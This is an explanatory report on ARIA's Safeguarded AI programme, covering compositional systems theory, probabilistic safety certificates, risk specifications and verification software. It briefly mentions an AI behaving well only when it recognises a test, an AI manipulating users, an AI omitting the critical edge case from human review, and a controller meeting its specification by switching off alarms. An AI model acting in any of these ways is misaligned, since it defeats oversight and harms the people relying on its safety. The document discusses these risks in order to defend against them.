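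The workshop's guests mostly agreed on double categories, which have two kinds of arrow. In a double category of systems, one kind joins systems together and the other compares them. In *Towards a double operadic theory of systems* (2025), Libkind and Myers developed this idea into a general framework. They begin by granting that people don't agree on what a "system" is and don't need to. Anyone using the framework has to specify what counts as a system in their field, what its interface is, how interfaces connect, and when one system simulates or coarse-grains another. If the answers satisfy certain rules, the framework's general results apply.

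Libkind and Myers then showed how to construct such theories for several large families of systems. Differential equations and Markov decision processes (Markov processes in which someone also chooses actions) compose by passing outputs to inputs. Petri nets compose by gluing parts together. Other systems, including some from classical mechanics, compose by sharing variables. Comparisons between components also yield comparisons between the systems built from them. For example, if an engineer replaces a detailed battery model with a coarse-grained one, and the connections match, the framework gives the corresponding relation between the two models of the whole grid. Some earlier frameworks couldn't compare systems with different interfaces, and others assumed that every interface divides neatly into inputs and outputs.

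This largely meets the call's requirements for many model types, ways to compose them and relations between them. It helps less with mixed models, because a framework that treats Petri nets and differential equations in the same style doesn't by itself join one to the other, although Libkind and Myers give general recipes for some translations between theories. ARIA funds Myers, who works at Topos Research UK, to develop double categorical systems theory. The approach predates the grant, since Dalrymple's 2024 thesis already cited Myers's draft textbook.

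Wang (2025), in *Nondeterministic Behaviours in Double Categorical Systems Theory*, noted problems with the framework's existing treatment of how unpredictable systems behave over time. Knowing how likely each state is at each moment isn't enough to describe such a system. A machine that is either permanently broken or permanently sound, with equal chances, has a 50% chance of working on any given day, and so does a machine whose state is decided by a fair coin toss each day. But the first has a 50% chance of working for ten days running, and the second about 0.1%. Wang therefore keeps the joint probabilities of states at different times, and works out the behaviour of a combined system from that of its parts by assuming that the parts are independent once the behaviour of their shared connection is known.

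Wang can also use names to represent unknown choices, much as Liell-Cock and Staton do. The paper therefore combines the two main lines of theory, composition and mixed uncertainty. Wang worked at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris and acknowledges no ARIA funding, so the paper is a sign of outside interest in the programme's ideas rather than one of its outputs. He described the use of such modelling for safer AI as "still hypothetical at this stage".

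The result that fits the programme's purpose best came in April 2026. Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, showed how to combine safety proofs for separate components into a proof for the whole system. Both authors acknowledge ARIA grants. In the simplest case, someone proves two things about each component:

if its state is safe and its input meets the assumption, its next state is safe

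if its state is safe, its output meets the guarantee

Suppose a battery stays in a safe state as long as nothing draws too much current, and guarantees a steady voltage while it is safe. A pump stays in a safe state as long as the voltage is steady, and guarantees that it won't draw too much current while it is safe. Each relies on the other, but the reasoning isn't circular, because each component's output depends only on its present state. If both start in safe states, both guarantees hold now. Each component's assumption is therefore met, so both will be in safe states at the next step, and the same argument applies to every later step. The only extra work is to check that, given the wiring, the parts' guarantees imply the assumptions the parts need.

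A second rule lets a detailed model inherit any certificate that a simplified, or coarse-grained, version of it has. Capucci and Myers proved that both rules hold for simple state machines, partially observable Markov decision processes (in which the decision-maker sees only part of the state) and differential equations with inputs. This result strongly supports the bet on category theory, because a single argument covers three kinds of model that different communities usually study. The rules also help with version control, because an engineer who replaces the pump with one that has the same assumption and guarantee needs a new proof only for the pump. Capucci and Myers worked out the algebra but left software that uses it to future work.

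ARIA's other projects target more of the requirements. Ohad Kammar's team in Edinburgh is working on a "core representation" for safeguarded AI, which sounds closest to the common language itself. Amar Hadzihasanovic in Tallinn is developing the syntax and semantics of a richer kind of Petri net. Fernando Rosas at Sussex is studying world models that work at several scales, which is relevant to coarse-graining. A common language needs all of this work to fit together. Liell-Cock and Staton's result and Capucci and Myers's result each meet a requirement in theory, but a programmer could not implement the common language from either one.

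### People in the model

An obvious objection to the whole programme is that a world model will never represent people and institutions in enough detail to prove anything useful about them. Physicists can write equations for a power line, but nobody has equations nearly as good for a crowd, a ministry or a market, and better mathematics can't make up for that missing knowledge.

Nondeterminism partly solves this problem. A modeller who can't predict what someone will do can leave the choice open, and any guarantee then holds whatever the person does. But people watch a system and respond to it, so they resemble the person who picks after seeing the coin. The resulting range may run from 0% to 100%, which is correct but useless. To narrow it, the modeller has to assume something about how people behave, and the guarantee then depends on that assumption.

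Dalrymple responded by starting with applications where the problem is small. These had to be "predictable in principle". They also had to be "known in principle", which ruled out fields where measurement is very difficult. A power grid fits fairly well because people affect it mainly through their total demand, which operators measure and forecast every day. He was more wary of models of crime or social outcomes, and warned that their structure as well as their numbers can encode bias "in hard-to-notice ways".

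This is a good answer for the demonstrations, but not for his larger ambition. In the theory call, Dalrymple hoped that the language would eventually be used to model all the processes critical to protecting humanity from catastrophe. Those models would have to include governments, companies and frightened people, which his criteria exclude. Even one of his own examples, the effect of a lockdown on electricity demand, depends partly on how many people obey the lockdown.

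Ammann suggests that in fields such as epidemiology and macroeconomics, where the causes themselves are uncertain, verification may have to check whether models are consistent rather than correct. Such checks could be very useful to scientists, but they wouldn't be enough for a gatekeeper, which needs a model that matches the world.

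## Safety specifications and proof certificates

In his 2024 thesis, Dalrymple wrote out his sample specification, the 1 in 10,000 limit on harm that doing nothing would have avoided, as a formula. In slightly simplified notation:

P over ω [ for some person v: Harmed(v) in WorldModel(AIController, ω) and not Harmed(v) in WorldModel(DoNothing, ω) ] < 10⁻⁴

### The harm formula, term by term

The symbol ω stands for one complete outcome of everything uncertain, such as tomorrow's wind and which transformer fails. WorldModel takes a controller and an ω and produces a trajectory. Harmed(v) is true if person v comes to harm in that trajectory. For each ω, the formula compares two trajectories, one under the AI controller and one under a controller that does nothing. The total probability of every ω in which at least one person comes to harm in the first trajectory but not in the second must be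 below 1 in 10,000.

The do-nothing comparison matters because some harm happens whoever runs the grid. Suppose storms have a 1 in 1,000 chance of harming someone if the controller does nothing. A limit of 1 in 10,000 on all harm would then rule out every controller that couldn't cut that risk by at least nine tenths, including many that made the grid safer. With the comparison, the limit applies only to harm to people who would have been unharmed if the controller had done nothing.

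The formula is also stricter than a comparison of total risk. A controller could prevent all the storm harm but have a 1 in 2,000 chance of cutting off someone who would have kept their power. That would halve the overall risk, but it would be five times the limit, because preventing harm to some people doesn't offset causing harm to others.

One drawback of this rule is that a controller that does nothing passes automatically, so Dalrymple also wanted specifications for success at the task. Another is that the rule depends on what "nothing" means. A power grid needs constant adjustment, and if nobody adjusted it in the baseline, it would soon collapse and harm many people. A reckless controller could then harm those same people without breaking the rule. For a grid, the sensible baseline is probably that the existing operators keep running it.

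The formula also treats harm to one person and harm to a million people as equally bad, and it has no unit of time. If each trajectory covers a day, a risk just under the limit adds up to about 3.6% a year.

Mathematics can't determine what counts as harm, such as whether a two-minute power cut or a higher bill qualifies. Dalrymple left such questions to the "collective deliberation" of the people affected. He warned that a method for making AI obey arbitrary specifications carries a substantial risk that those specifications won't reflect everyone they affect. In a later version of his thesis, he moved work on these questions out of the machine-learning part so that several academic groups could pursue it openly.

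Comparing the two trajectories also makes the formula counterfactual, because nobody observes both for the same ω. Dalrymple expected to need an extended language for such questions. Most of the properties he wanted to prove have a simpler form: if condition A holds at one time, the probability that condition B holds at a later time lies within a stated range.

### A certificate for a backlog

A small example shows how a certificate works.

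A repair team starts with a backlog of one job. At each step, the backlog rises by one with probability 1/3 or falls by one with probability 2/3. The process stops if the backlog reaches 0, and a backlog of 15 is unsafe. The specification requires the chance of ever reaching 15 to be below 10⁻⁴.

Nobody can check every possible history, because there are infinitely many. The certificate is instead a single function of the backlog x:

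V(x) = 2^(x−15)

When the backlog rises by one, V doubles, and when it falls by one, V halves. The average value of V after the next step is therefore:

(1/3) × 2V(x) + (2/3) × V(x)/2 = V(x)

So V doesn't grow on average, and its average when the process ends can't exceed its value at the start. V is also never negative and equals 1 at the unsafe level, so that final average is at least the probability of reaching 15. Together these facts give:

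P(the backlog ever reaches 15) ≤ V(1) = 2⁻¹⁴ ≈ 0.00006

This is below the limit, so the system passes. Mathematicians use the term "supermartingale" for a quantity that doesn't grow on average. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2025) traces the general rule to work by Harold Kushner in 1965.

The checker confirms that V is never negative, that V is at least 1 at the unsafe level, that V doesn't grow on average at any backlog from 1 to 14, and that V(1) is below the limit. This takes only 14 short sums and a few comparisons.

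If an AI instead proposed 3^(x−15), which would give a much smaller bound of about 0.0000002, the checker would reject it because that function grows by 22% on average at each step.

The certificate's bound is twice the exact probability of failure, which is 1 in 32,767, or about 0.00003. It would be hard to get a bound this close by testing. To show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 10⁻⁴, engineers would need about 30,000 runs without a failure, and this system, though acceptable, would fail at least once in that many runs about 60% of the time.

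### When the model is wrong

Now suppose the engineers misjudged how fast jobs arrive, and the backlog really rises with probability 0.4. The true chance of reaching 15 becomes:

(1.5 − 1) / (1.5¹⁵ − 1) ≈ 0.0011

This is eleven times the limit. The old certificate is still a correct proof about the old model, so the checker will accept it until someone notices the mistake and corrects the model. The checker would then reject the certificate immediately, because V would grow by 10% on average at each step.

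The main objection is that a guarantee holds only relative to its model. Andrew Dickson and other critics have raised this point in arguing that formal verification can do only so much for AI safety. Testing does better here because the real system would fail about 34 times in 30,000 runs, whatever the engineers believed about it. Runs in a simulator with the same wrong arrival rate would not reveal the problem. So it would be a mistake to replace tests with proofs.

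Supporters of the approach accept the logic of the objection, and their replies are ways to make a wrong assumption less dangerous.

One reply is to prove the limit for a whole set of models, as with the credal sets in the common language. The backlog certificate already does this in part, because it holds whenever the probability of a rise is between 0 and 1/3, even if that probability changes at every step. A lower probability only makes V shrink on average. If the set includes 0.4, no certificate can prove the limit, because the limit is false at that probability. The engineers would then have to measure the arrival rate more precisely or improve the system.

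The system meets the limit only up to a probability of about 0.354, so an error of just over two percentage points would invalidate the guarantee. Very small risks are often this sensitive to the inputs. If jobs sometimes arrive five at a time, widening a set of models in which they always arrive one at a time does not help.

Run-time monitoring, which in this example means counting how often the backlog rises, can catch some of the remaining errors. It takes about 300 steps to tell a probability of 0.4 from 1/3 with reasonable confidence. A run lasts about five steps on average, so the monitor would need data from about 60 runs, and there is about a 7% chance that the backlog would reach 15 in one of them. The monitor would probably raise the alarm in time, but this is a much weaker assurance than the original guarantee.

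A backup controller is a better answer where a safe fallback exists. Suppose it takes over when the backlog reaches 10 and turns away new jobs until the backlog has cleared. The backlog can then never reach 15, whatever the arrival rate. This guarantee still assumes that jobs arrive one at a time, that the count is accurate and that the team can refuse work, but these assumptions are much easier to check than a probability. In the theory call, Dalrymple described training backup controllers as the most promising route to certifiable systems.

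Some systems lack such a fallback. A grid operator can shed load, but that cuts off customers and may itself count as harm, and an aircraft in flight can't stop.

In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio suggests a guardrail that would check each answer while the AI is running. It would estimate an upper bound on the chance that the answer violates the specification, and reject the answer if the risk looked too high. Bengio calls tests before deployment "spot checks" and worries that an AI might behave well only because it recognises the test. The guardrail would also help in situations that the designers hadn't foreseen. But its estimates would depend on an understanding of the world that could be wrong, and Bengio presents a guarantee that applies in every context as a long-term goal.

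The objection is hardest to answer when the model has to include people. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the general approach and argues that above some threshold of risk or capability, developers should have to show that their systems are safe. A commenter who had spent part of a PhD on program synthesis replied by asking how anyone would produce "a sound overapproximation of human psychology", meaning a model that allows for everything people might do. The commenter also asked what fraction of economically valuable work would be covered if AI were used only for tasks that people can formally verify.

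This seems to be the right question, because no one has shown how to write a useful model of how an AI might manipulate its users.

### The kinds of certificate

In the theory call, Dalrymple wanted the common language to check at least two kinds of certificate and to leave room for more. In his 2024 thesis, he hoped to unify as many kinds as possible, so that an AI could use whichever suited the problem.

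| Certificate | What it contains | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov function | A quantity, like energy, that keeps falling as the system runs | The system settles down |
| Barrier function | A quantity that starts low, is high in every unsafe state and can't cross the gap | The system never becomes unsafe |
| Supermartingale | A quantity that doesn't grow on average | The chance of becoming unsafe is below a limit |
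| Bound propagation | Ranges that contain every possible value at each stage of a calculation | A neural network's output stays within limits |
| Branch-and-bound tree | A division of all possibilities into cases, with a bound for each | No case breaks the limit |
| Positivstellensatz certificate | An algebraic identity between polynomials | An inequality holds throughout a region |
| Solver proof | The steps by which an automatic logic solver reached its answer | A formula has no counterexample |
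| Well-founded induction | A measure that can't go on falling for ever | A process ends, or a property holds for every case |

Lyapunov functions, barrier functions and supermartingales are closely related. Ammann calls Lyapunov functions the canonical example of a compact object whose existence implies the property of interest. Barrier functions apply the idea to safety, and supermartingales extend it to random systems. The function V for the backlog is both a supermartingale and a barrier function for a random system.

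Dalrymple expected to combine the different kinds of proof certificate, using induction and case analysis to reduce a system with unlimited possibilities to a finite number of bounded regions, and then a numerical certificate for each region.

Researchers have little hope of finding a suitable V by hand for most complicated systems, so they now often train a neural network to be V. They train it until it meets the conditions on sample data, then use a separate method to check that it meets them everywhere. *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks* (Abate, Edwards and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a neural supermartingale produced a tighter bound than a linear one, and adding neurons tightened it further.

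A neural V is harder to check. In the backlog example, the checker had to look at 14 states, but a pendulum or a grid has a continuous range of states, and the inequality must hold for all of them. Proving this can take a large solver, whose complexity makes it hard to trust. The solver can avoid this problem by producing a proof that a small checker can confirm. Dalrymple's thesis cites 2023 work by Ekaterina Komendantskaya, now one of the programme's Creators, and colleagues on a certified checker for proofs about neural networks. This work predates her ARIA funding, but it addresses one of the weakest points in the design.

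### Results on richer specifications

The backlog specification is about a single bad event. Many real requirements, such as "operators eventually clear every alarm" or "the voltage stays above a minimum until the grid has recovered", involve order and repetition. Engineers write these in temporal logic, which adds words like "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic.

Abate and colleagues, partly funded by ARIA, produced the first supermartingale certificates that put upper and lower limits on the probability of meeting any specification in the standard form of temporal logic. Each certificate has two parts. The first works like the backlog's V and limits the chance that the system leaves some region. The second shows that the system is certain to meet the specification if it stays in that region. The chance of staying in the region is therefore a lower limit on the chance of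 meeting the specification.

They tested the method on small examples. In one, a gambler starts with 10 coins and each round wins one with probability 0.51 or loses one with probability 0.49, so the true chance of eventually going broke is about 67.0%. Using quadratic polynomials for the lower limit, their program proved in under nine seconds that the chance lies between 38.0% and 67.1%. Fifth-degree polynomials raised the lower limit to 62.1% but took 88 seconds. The gambler could win any number of coins, so the system has infinitely many states, which ordinary exhaustive methods can't handle. The example is still much simpler than a power grid, whose state takes thousands of numbers to describe rather than one.

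A failed search for a certificate can mean that the system is unsafe, that the search missed an existing certificate, or that this kind of certificate can't prove the property. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Ichtchenko and colleagues, 2026) rules out the third explanation for systems whose states can be listed one by one, even if the list never ends. It proves that if such a system is certain to satisfy a temporal specification, a certificate exists. If the system satisfies the specification only with some probability, certificates exist that come arbitrarily close to that probability. The result doesn't yet cover continuous quantities such as voltage.

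This work, which ARIA also supported, is a theoretical advance because researchers had lacked a complete rule for certificates that assign a single number to each state, the kind that existing programs can search for. But proving that a certificate exists doesn't provide a way to find it.

One promising place to look is in the training process. Reinforcement learning often estimates a value function, which gives the total reward that a controller can expect from each state, with later rewards counting for less. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, proved that with a suitable reward, a simple subtraction turns this function into a certificate:

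W(s) = 1/(1 − γ) − value(s)

Here γ sets how quickly later rewards lose weight, and 1/(1 − γ) is the largest possible total reward when each step earns at most 1. The theorem requires a controller that is certain to satisfy the specification and a limit on its average time to reach the rewarded states.

Abate, Contro and colleagues tested this on a slippery maze of 20 by 20 cells, in which a move goes in the intended direction two thirds of the time and sideways otherwise. For each of eight specifications, they compared a controller that satisfied it with one that didn't. The certificate was valid for all eight controllers that satisfied their specification and invalid for the other eight, and PRISM, an established verification program, confirmed the results. If the approach scales, training would produce a certificate with little extra work. But the maze was small enough to calculate the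 value function exactly, whereas a large system would need a neural network to approximate it. Even a small approximation error could violate the certificate's conditions, and they left testing this to future work.

### How large a system can anyone certify?

Real machines also run in continuous time, so a proof that covers only one moment in every second could miss a failure in between. Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2024), in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, closed this gap with ARIA funding. Their method trains a neural certificate and then checks it by bound propagation. If the certificate is at most α where the system starts and at least β in every unsafe state, and meets their other conditions, the system avoids the unsafe states on its way to the target with probability at least:

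1 − α/β

The backlog example has the same form, with α = 2⁻¹⁴ and β = 1. Neustroev and colleagues applied the method to standard test problems, including an inverted pendulum, which a neural controller must balance upright despite random disturbances. An inverted pendulum ordinarily has only two state variables, its angle and its speed.

The most impressive practical result is in computer hardware. *Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024) tests neural certificates on 194 standard verification problems for digital circuits. The paper's program runs a circuit design at random and trains a network whose output falls whenever the design takes a certain kind of step. A violation would need infinitely many such steps, and the output can't fall for ever, so a valid network rules out any violation. A solver then checks the network against every possible step. For any time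 limit under five hours, the program completed on average 60% more tasks than ABC, a leading academic tool, and 11% more than the leading commercial tool. This is good evidence that learned certificates can compete on problems engineers care about, though the circuits involve no probability or physics.

Capucci and Myers offer a different way to verify large systems, with rules that combine proofs about separate components. Once software can apply them, these rules could matter more for a grid than any improvement in the search for a single large certificate, but they don't help to split up one big neural network.

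That is a problem for Dalrymple's target of 10⁸ parameters, which none of these demonstrations comes close to. The comparison is a little unfair, because he asked only that the language could handle such a network. Storing 10⁸ parameters takes only about 400 megabytes at four bytes each, but proving things about the network is much harder. A network of this size might have ten layers of about 3,200 neurons each. If each neuron can be on or off, there are up to 2^32,000 combinations, and a proof has to cover every one that can occur. Neustroev and colleagues point out that networks used for control are typically much smaller than those for vision or language, which is one reason verifying them is feasible at all.

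The backup design may get around this limit. If a small, certified controller can always take over in time, the proof has to cover only that controller and the rule for switching to it, not the large network.

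## The software platform, its interfaces and the social questions

A certificate is of little use until software can store it, match it to the right version of a model and check it. In the February 2025 call, Dalrymple offered £14.2m for a platform that would do this and for its user interfaces.

### What the platform had to do

The core of the platform was a version-control system for world models and specifications. Programmers use such systems to record every change to their code, try out changes on separate branches and merge the ones they want. Most version-control tools compare text line by line, which works poorly when the parts of a file depend on one another. *Tenfold*, a newsletter from Ink & Switch, a research lab in the programme, gives the example of the Godot game engine. Godot stores scenes as text, so ordinary tools can track them, but those tools fail to preserve links within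 the files and can leave a project that won't open. Dalrymple wanted to avoid such problems by building the system on principles from database theory.

The platform also had to check types and proofs. Type checking catches expressions that make no sense, such as a voltage added to a probability, before anyone tries to prove things about them. The proof formats listed in the call are the output of automatic solvers, neural barrier certificates, branch-and-bound certificates, certificates that a polynomial is positive, proofs in the proof assistant Lean 4, and proofs in eRHL, a logic for comparing programs that make random choices. The theorists could add other formats.

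With so many formats, an AI system can use whichever suits its problem, but people have to trust more code. Half a dozen checkers are harder to audit than one small one, especially if each needs its own code to translate the world model. A mistake in translation could produce a valid proof about the wrong system.

Dalrymple also asked for strong encryption, flexible permissions, fast routines for combining models, and a shared workspace for people and AI assistants, like those programmers already use. Later, AI agents would submit claims about a specific saved version of a neural controller and, if verification failed, get back a counterexample or a helpful error message. The platform might also package the verified controller for deployment, with high assurance that the packaged program computes exactly the function that was verified. This assurance matters because a proof about a network's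 mathematics doesn't rule out a bug in the code that runs it.

### One change, from edit to accepted proof

The repair backlog example from the discussion of certificates shows how these pieces would work together. The backlog starts at one job, rises by one with probability 1/3 and otherwise falls by one, and must have less than a 0.0001 chance of reaching 15. Suppose new records show that the probability of a rise is really 0.35.

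An engineer asks an AI assistant to update the model. The assistant makes the change on a separate branch, so the approved model stays as it was. The type checker confirms that the chances of a rise and a fall still add up to 1. It would reject a patch that raised the chance of a rise to 0.35 without lowering the chance of a fall to 0.65.

The platform then tests the old certificate, V(x) = 2^(x−15), against the new model:

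0.35 × 2V(x) + 0.65 × V(x)/2 = 1.025 V(x)

V now grows by 2.5% on average at each step, so the checker rejects it and returns a backlog at which the condition fails. The AI tries replacing the 2 with 13/7, the ratio of 0.65 to 0.35. This stops V from growing on average, but it proves only that the risk is at most (13/7)^(−14), or about 0.00017, which the checker reports is above the limit. The system may still be safe, because the bound may be too loose.

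On the third attempt, the AI proposes:

V(x) = ((13/7)^x − 1) / ((13/7)^15 − 1)

This function is 0 when the backlog is empty and 1 when the backlog reaches 15, and it doesn't grow on average in between. Its value at the starting backlog is about 0.00008, so the checker accepts it. The engineer reviews the patch and merges it, and the platform stores the new model with its certificate.

The engineer never has to read the certificate, but someone has to decide whether 0.35 is the right number, because the platform can't check that.

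### The 2026 design for fleets of agents

In the May 2026 thesis, Ammann argued that existing proof software was designed for humans, and that the programme now needed software for many AI agents working in parallel on proofs that might be several orders of magnitude larger. She called the design "current thinking", so it sets out aims rather than describing finished software.

| Feature | February 2025 call | May 2026 thesis | Is it new? |
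|---|---|---|---|
| Main users | People with AI assistants, and AI training loops | Fleets of AI agents | Yes |
| Storage | Structured, versioned models and specifications | Programs, specifications and proofs as structured objects | Mostly restated |
| Proof checking | A service that other software can call | A possible condition for saving a change | Yes |
| Speed | Fast routines for combining models | Many proofs checked at once, close to the AI model | Mostly new |
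| Copies | Distributed version control | A working copy for each agent, merged later | Partly restated |
| Failed proofs | Counterexamples and error messages | Counterexamples stored and used in the next search | Partly restated |

Structured storage is the old aim, now extended to ordinary programs. Local copies aren't very new either, since distributed version control usually gives each user a copy. Ink & Switch was already building its part of the platform on Automerge, a tool for merging separately edited copies, before Ammann published the thesis.

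The change to proof checking follows much more directly from better AI. An ordinary database can refuse an order from a customer who doesn't exist, and Ammann wants the platform to be able to refuse a change that comes without a valid proof. A few engineers can remember to run a checker and ask one another about doubtful results, but thousands of agents may produce more work than anyone could vet. If the platform stores only proved theorems, each agent can build on the others' work without trusting them, as long as the checker and its axioms are sound.

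Parallel checking matters for the same reason. If a thousand agents each submit a proof that takes one second to check, a single checker needs almost 17 minutes for all of them. Agents that search by trying a step and checking it before trying another would spend nearly all their time waiting.

Merging is harder because two changes can each meet the risk limit but exceed it together. Suppose one agent changes the backlog model's probability from 1/3 to 0.35, as above, and proves a risk of 0.00008, while another agent working on the old model allows the backlog to start at two jobs instead of one and proves a risk of 0.00009. With both changes, the risk is about 0.00023, more than twice the limit. A tool that merges text would probably combine the two edits without reporting a conflict, because they change different lines. Ammann wants a failed merge to identify the violated constraint, which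 here would be the limit on risk.

The platform therefore has to check proofs again when copies are merged, even if every agent proved its own work. Ammann wants this checking to be incremental, so that a new fact doesn't force the platform to recheck everything. The time this saves depends on how many proofs a change affects. A new repair rate for one pump may affect one proof, while a new voltage limit could affect proofs across the whole grid.

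Keeping the copies up to date is difficult even without fleets of agents. Ink & Switch reported that its synchronisation servers sometimes timed out under heavy load, particularly with large changes or very active documents. It has been developing a replacement called Subduction, which splits documents into chunks and sends only what each copy needs. Agents could make the problem much worse by writing far more than people do. They also make permissions more important, although Ammann's list of platform features omits the encryption and permissions that were in the 2025 call. Ink & Switch is working on both through an access-control system called Keyhive.

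Most of the platform's components already exist. Matteo Capucci, one of the theorists, wrote in a comment on Baez's *Safeguarded AI Meeting* (2025) that much of the work is "putting together already existing things" and that the innovation is mostly in doing it all at once. Ammann is similarly betting on combining databases, version control, proof assistants and compilers. The platform is therefore less likely to need a scientific breakthrough, but teams that are each skilled in one component still have to make their components work together.

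### Why people review the specification

The interface teams' job was to help people draw out, write and audit the parts that a proof checker can't judge. Drawing out a specification means turning what people know into something precise. A grid engineer may know that a certain transformer "shouldn't be pushed hard in summer" without having written down a temperature or a load. The interface might offer borderline cases until the engineer's answers settle the rule. Ammann also wants to handle knowledge spread across several people, none of whom could write the whole specification.

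For writing, she wants people and AI assistants to move freely between plain language, formal text and diagrams. Dalrymple had suggested starting with a tool that lets users edit string diagrams, the box-and-wire drawings used in category theory, directly on the screen. For auditing, the interfaces would show sample trajectories, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

Auditing the specification becomes the main human task because a machine can check a proof but not whether people asked for the right thing. If a specification requires the controller to send a crew within ten minutes of any alarm, a controller that switches off all the alarms would meet it. The proof would be valid, and even an expert who read every line might not notice the problem. A good interface would show a trajectory in which a transformer overheats, no alarm sounds and no crew is sent.

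In Ammann's account, people mainly have to trust the specifications "and surrounding assumptions". A short specification can govern a long piece of software, so reviewing only the specification saves a lot of work. For a physical system such as a power grid, the assumptions include a world model, which reviewers must also audit and which could be longer than the controller's code. Ammann's hope that a small team could audit the work of a much larger fleet of agents is therefore more plausible for software than for a grid.

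She also wants the interfaces to direct people's attention to where it's most needed. This is probably unavoidable at such speeds, but it means people also have to trust the selection. If an AI system picks the edge cases for review, it could leave out the one that matters. Reviewers would need a way to pick cases themselves, or at least a second, independent system to look for omissions.

### Who chooses the acceptable risk

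Even a perfectly clear specification needs a number for the acceptable risk. In the October 2024 call for social scientists, Dalrymple asked for ways to let representative groups of affected people deliberate about such numbers. He was particularly interested in societal risk curves, which the nuclear and aviation industries use. For each number N, such a curve sets a maximum frequency for accidents that kill at least N people.

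Unlike the programme's sample specification, these curves distinguish small accidents from large ones. Suppose people accept at most one fatal accident in 50 years, and at most one in 100,000 years that kills 100 or more. On average, one controller causes a single death every 100 years, and another causes a single accident every 10,000 years that kills 100 people. Both average one death per century, but the first meets both limits and the second breaks the limit on large accidents. Engineers could turn each point on a curve into a formal specification.

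People will still disagree about where to draw the curve, so Dalrymple asked for "quantitative bargaining solutions", which are rules for choosing an outcome when preferences conflict. The best known, John Nash's, takes each group's gain compared with having no agreement, multiplies these gains together, and picks the option with the largest product.

| Controller | Gain to households | Gain to factories | Sum | Product |
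|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1 | 9 | 8 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 9 | 20 |
| C | 1 | 9 | 10 | 9 |

In this invented example, adding up the gains would favour C, which gives households almost nothing, but Nash's rule picks B. The factories can't change this by doubling all their numbers, because that doubles every product. But if they falsely report their gain from B, the compromise, as 1 instead of 4, its product falls to 5 and C wins. A further difficulty, raised in Ammann's thesis, is that people's attitudes to risk may be only partly known.

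The call also covered the governance of AI developers and the effects of automation on jobs. Its suggestions included bylaws for the machine-learning organisation and insurance for workers in particular occupations. ARIA has since cancelled the machine-learning work for which the bylaws were mainly intended, but other developers could still adopt them.

Dalrymple planned to fund two to six social-science teams. If they started in spring 2025 as planned, their contracts of up to 18 months ended by about autumn 2026, roughly a year before the platform was due. Their ideas will probably have little effect on the platform unless the software teams adopted them early.

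### Trusting somebody else's proof

Regulators, customers and neighbouring grid operators would also have to rely on certificates that they didn't produce. Dalrymple's answer in 2025 was to require platform and interface teams to release their software under both the MIT and Apache 2 licences, which let almost anyone use and modify it. A regulator that distrusts a company can therefore run the checker itself. Dalrymple imagined the platform as part of a global system in which different parties could verify that AI systems complied with internationally agreed norms.

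The regulator also has to know that the proof is about the right system. A company could submit a valid certificate for a safe controller and install an unsafe one. A cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from a file, can tie the certificate to one version of the controller, but the regulator still needs evidence that the installed machine runs that file. Ammann treats this as an open problem and suggests building on supply-chain security and confidential computing, which protects data and programs while they are in use.

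Privacy is a further complication, because a grid operator may not want to publish a detailed map of its weak points. Ammann suggests zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a valid certificate exists without revealing its contents. But these could also hide the world model, which outsiders most need to inspect. The regulator would probably still need confidential access to the model, while the public could make do with the proof.

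### The teams, their software and the 12-month review

The start-up HASH leads the interface work. In May 2026, it linked several of its own tools to the programme, including Petrinaut, a browser-based editor and simulator for Petri nets; Brunch, a tool for people and AI agents to work together on formal models and specifications; and hgres, a database engine that records where data came from. HASH wrote that the 2026 design closely matched software it had been building for years. This suggests that much of the software didn't originate in the programme, although HASH was describing its own products.

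Ink & Switch is building GAIOS, a shared platform on which other teams can connect their modelling and simulation tools. In late 2025, Ink & Switch promised to share more of GAIOS, including the source code, "throughout the coming year". A third company, Obsidian Systems, says its multi-year work for the programme ranges from formal methods to the software that makes them usable, but it names no product.

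CatColab, a collaborative tool for building formal models, is less directly linked to the programme. Baez, a mathematician who chose not to join the programme, reported in August 2025 that ARIA largely funded the UK branch of the Topos Institute, and that Topos was demonstrating CatColab at a programme meeting. ARIA's money probably helps to develop CatColab, but the tool existed before the platform call, since Wang cites its public code as a 2024 release.

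The platform may also have become less work to build. According to Baez's later Azimuth post, *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), Dalrymple had narrowed the main effort to Libkind and Myers's theory of systems, a few example applications, and a "categorical core", which is software for programming with the concepts of category theory. Amar Hadzihasanovic, Owen Lynch and two others were expected to build this core. Baez warned that his account might contain errors, but if it is right, the programmers no longer have to support every theory team's formalism.

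The platform and interface teams' 12-month review was due around June 2026. ARIA gives no result on its programme page. It does state there that tooling contracts, funding and objectives were unchanged, but it wrote this when Ammann became Programme Director, before she published the new thesis in May, so it can't be the outcome of a June review. ARIA had decided months earlier to expand the tooling work, so the review was unlikely to end the whole effort, though it could have closed individual projects. ARIA also keeps a section for platform teams on its funded-projects page.

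## The machine-learning milestone and why it was cancelled

ARIA planned for a new machine-learning organisation to be one of the platform's main users, but never created it. In August 2024, Dalrymple described the organisation's task as showing in simulation that a controller with verified limits on harm could outperform uncertified ones.

How impressive a win would be depends on the competing systems. In the April 2025 call, Dalrymple gave the example of "LLM agent loops", in which software repeatedly asks a language model what to do next. Grid operators don't balance supply and demand that way, so beating such a loop would be weak evidence that a certified controller could replace the software they already use. Agent loops also improve with every new model, so they would have become harder to beat each year. A comparison with a working controller would have been a much better test. Dalrymple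 planned for the applications teams to supply the benchmarks, starting in one area, and he preferred areas that already had such a controller.

### The four objectives

The first thesis split the machine-learning work into numbered subareas. An interim version, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024), said this structure might change. In August 2024, Dalrymple replaced the subareas with four objectives because he expected a single organisation to do all the work. He also added an objective on coherent reasoning. The 2025 call kept all four and told applicants not to tackle them in isolation or in sequence.

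**World modelling** meant turning human knowledge into a formal model that people could audit and that agreed with current science. The model also had to predict the effects of interventions, which is harder than continuing a pattern in the data. For example, power cuts may be common on days when many repair crews are out. A model that had learned only this pattern might recommend keeping the crews at home to prevent power cuts.

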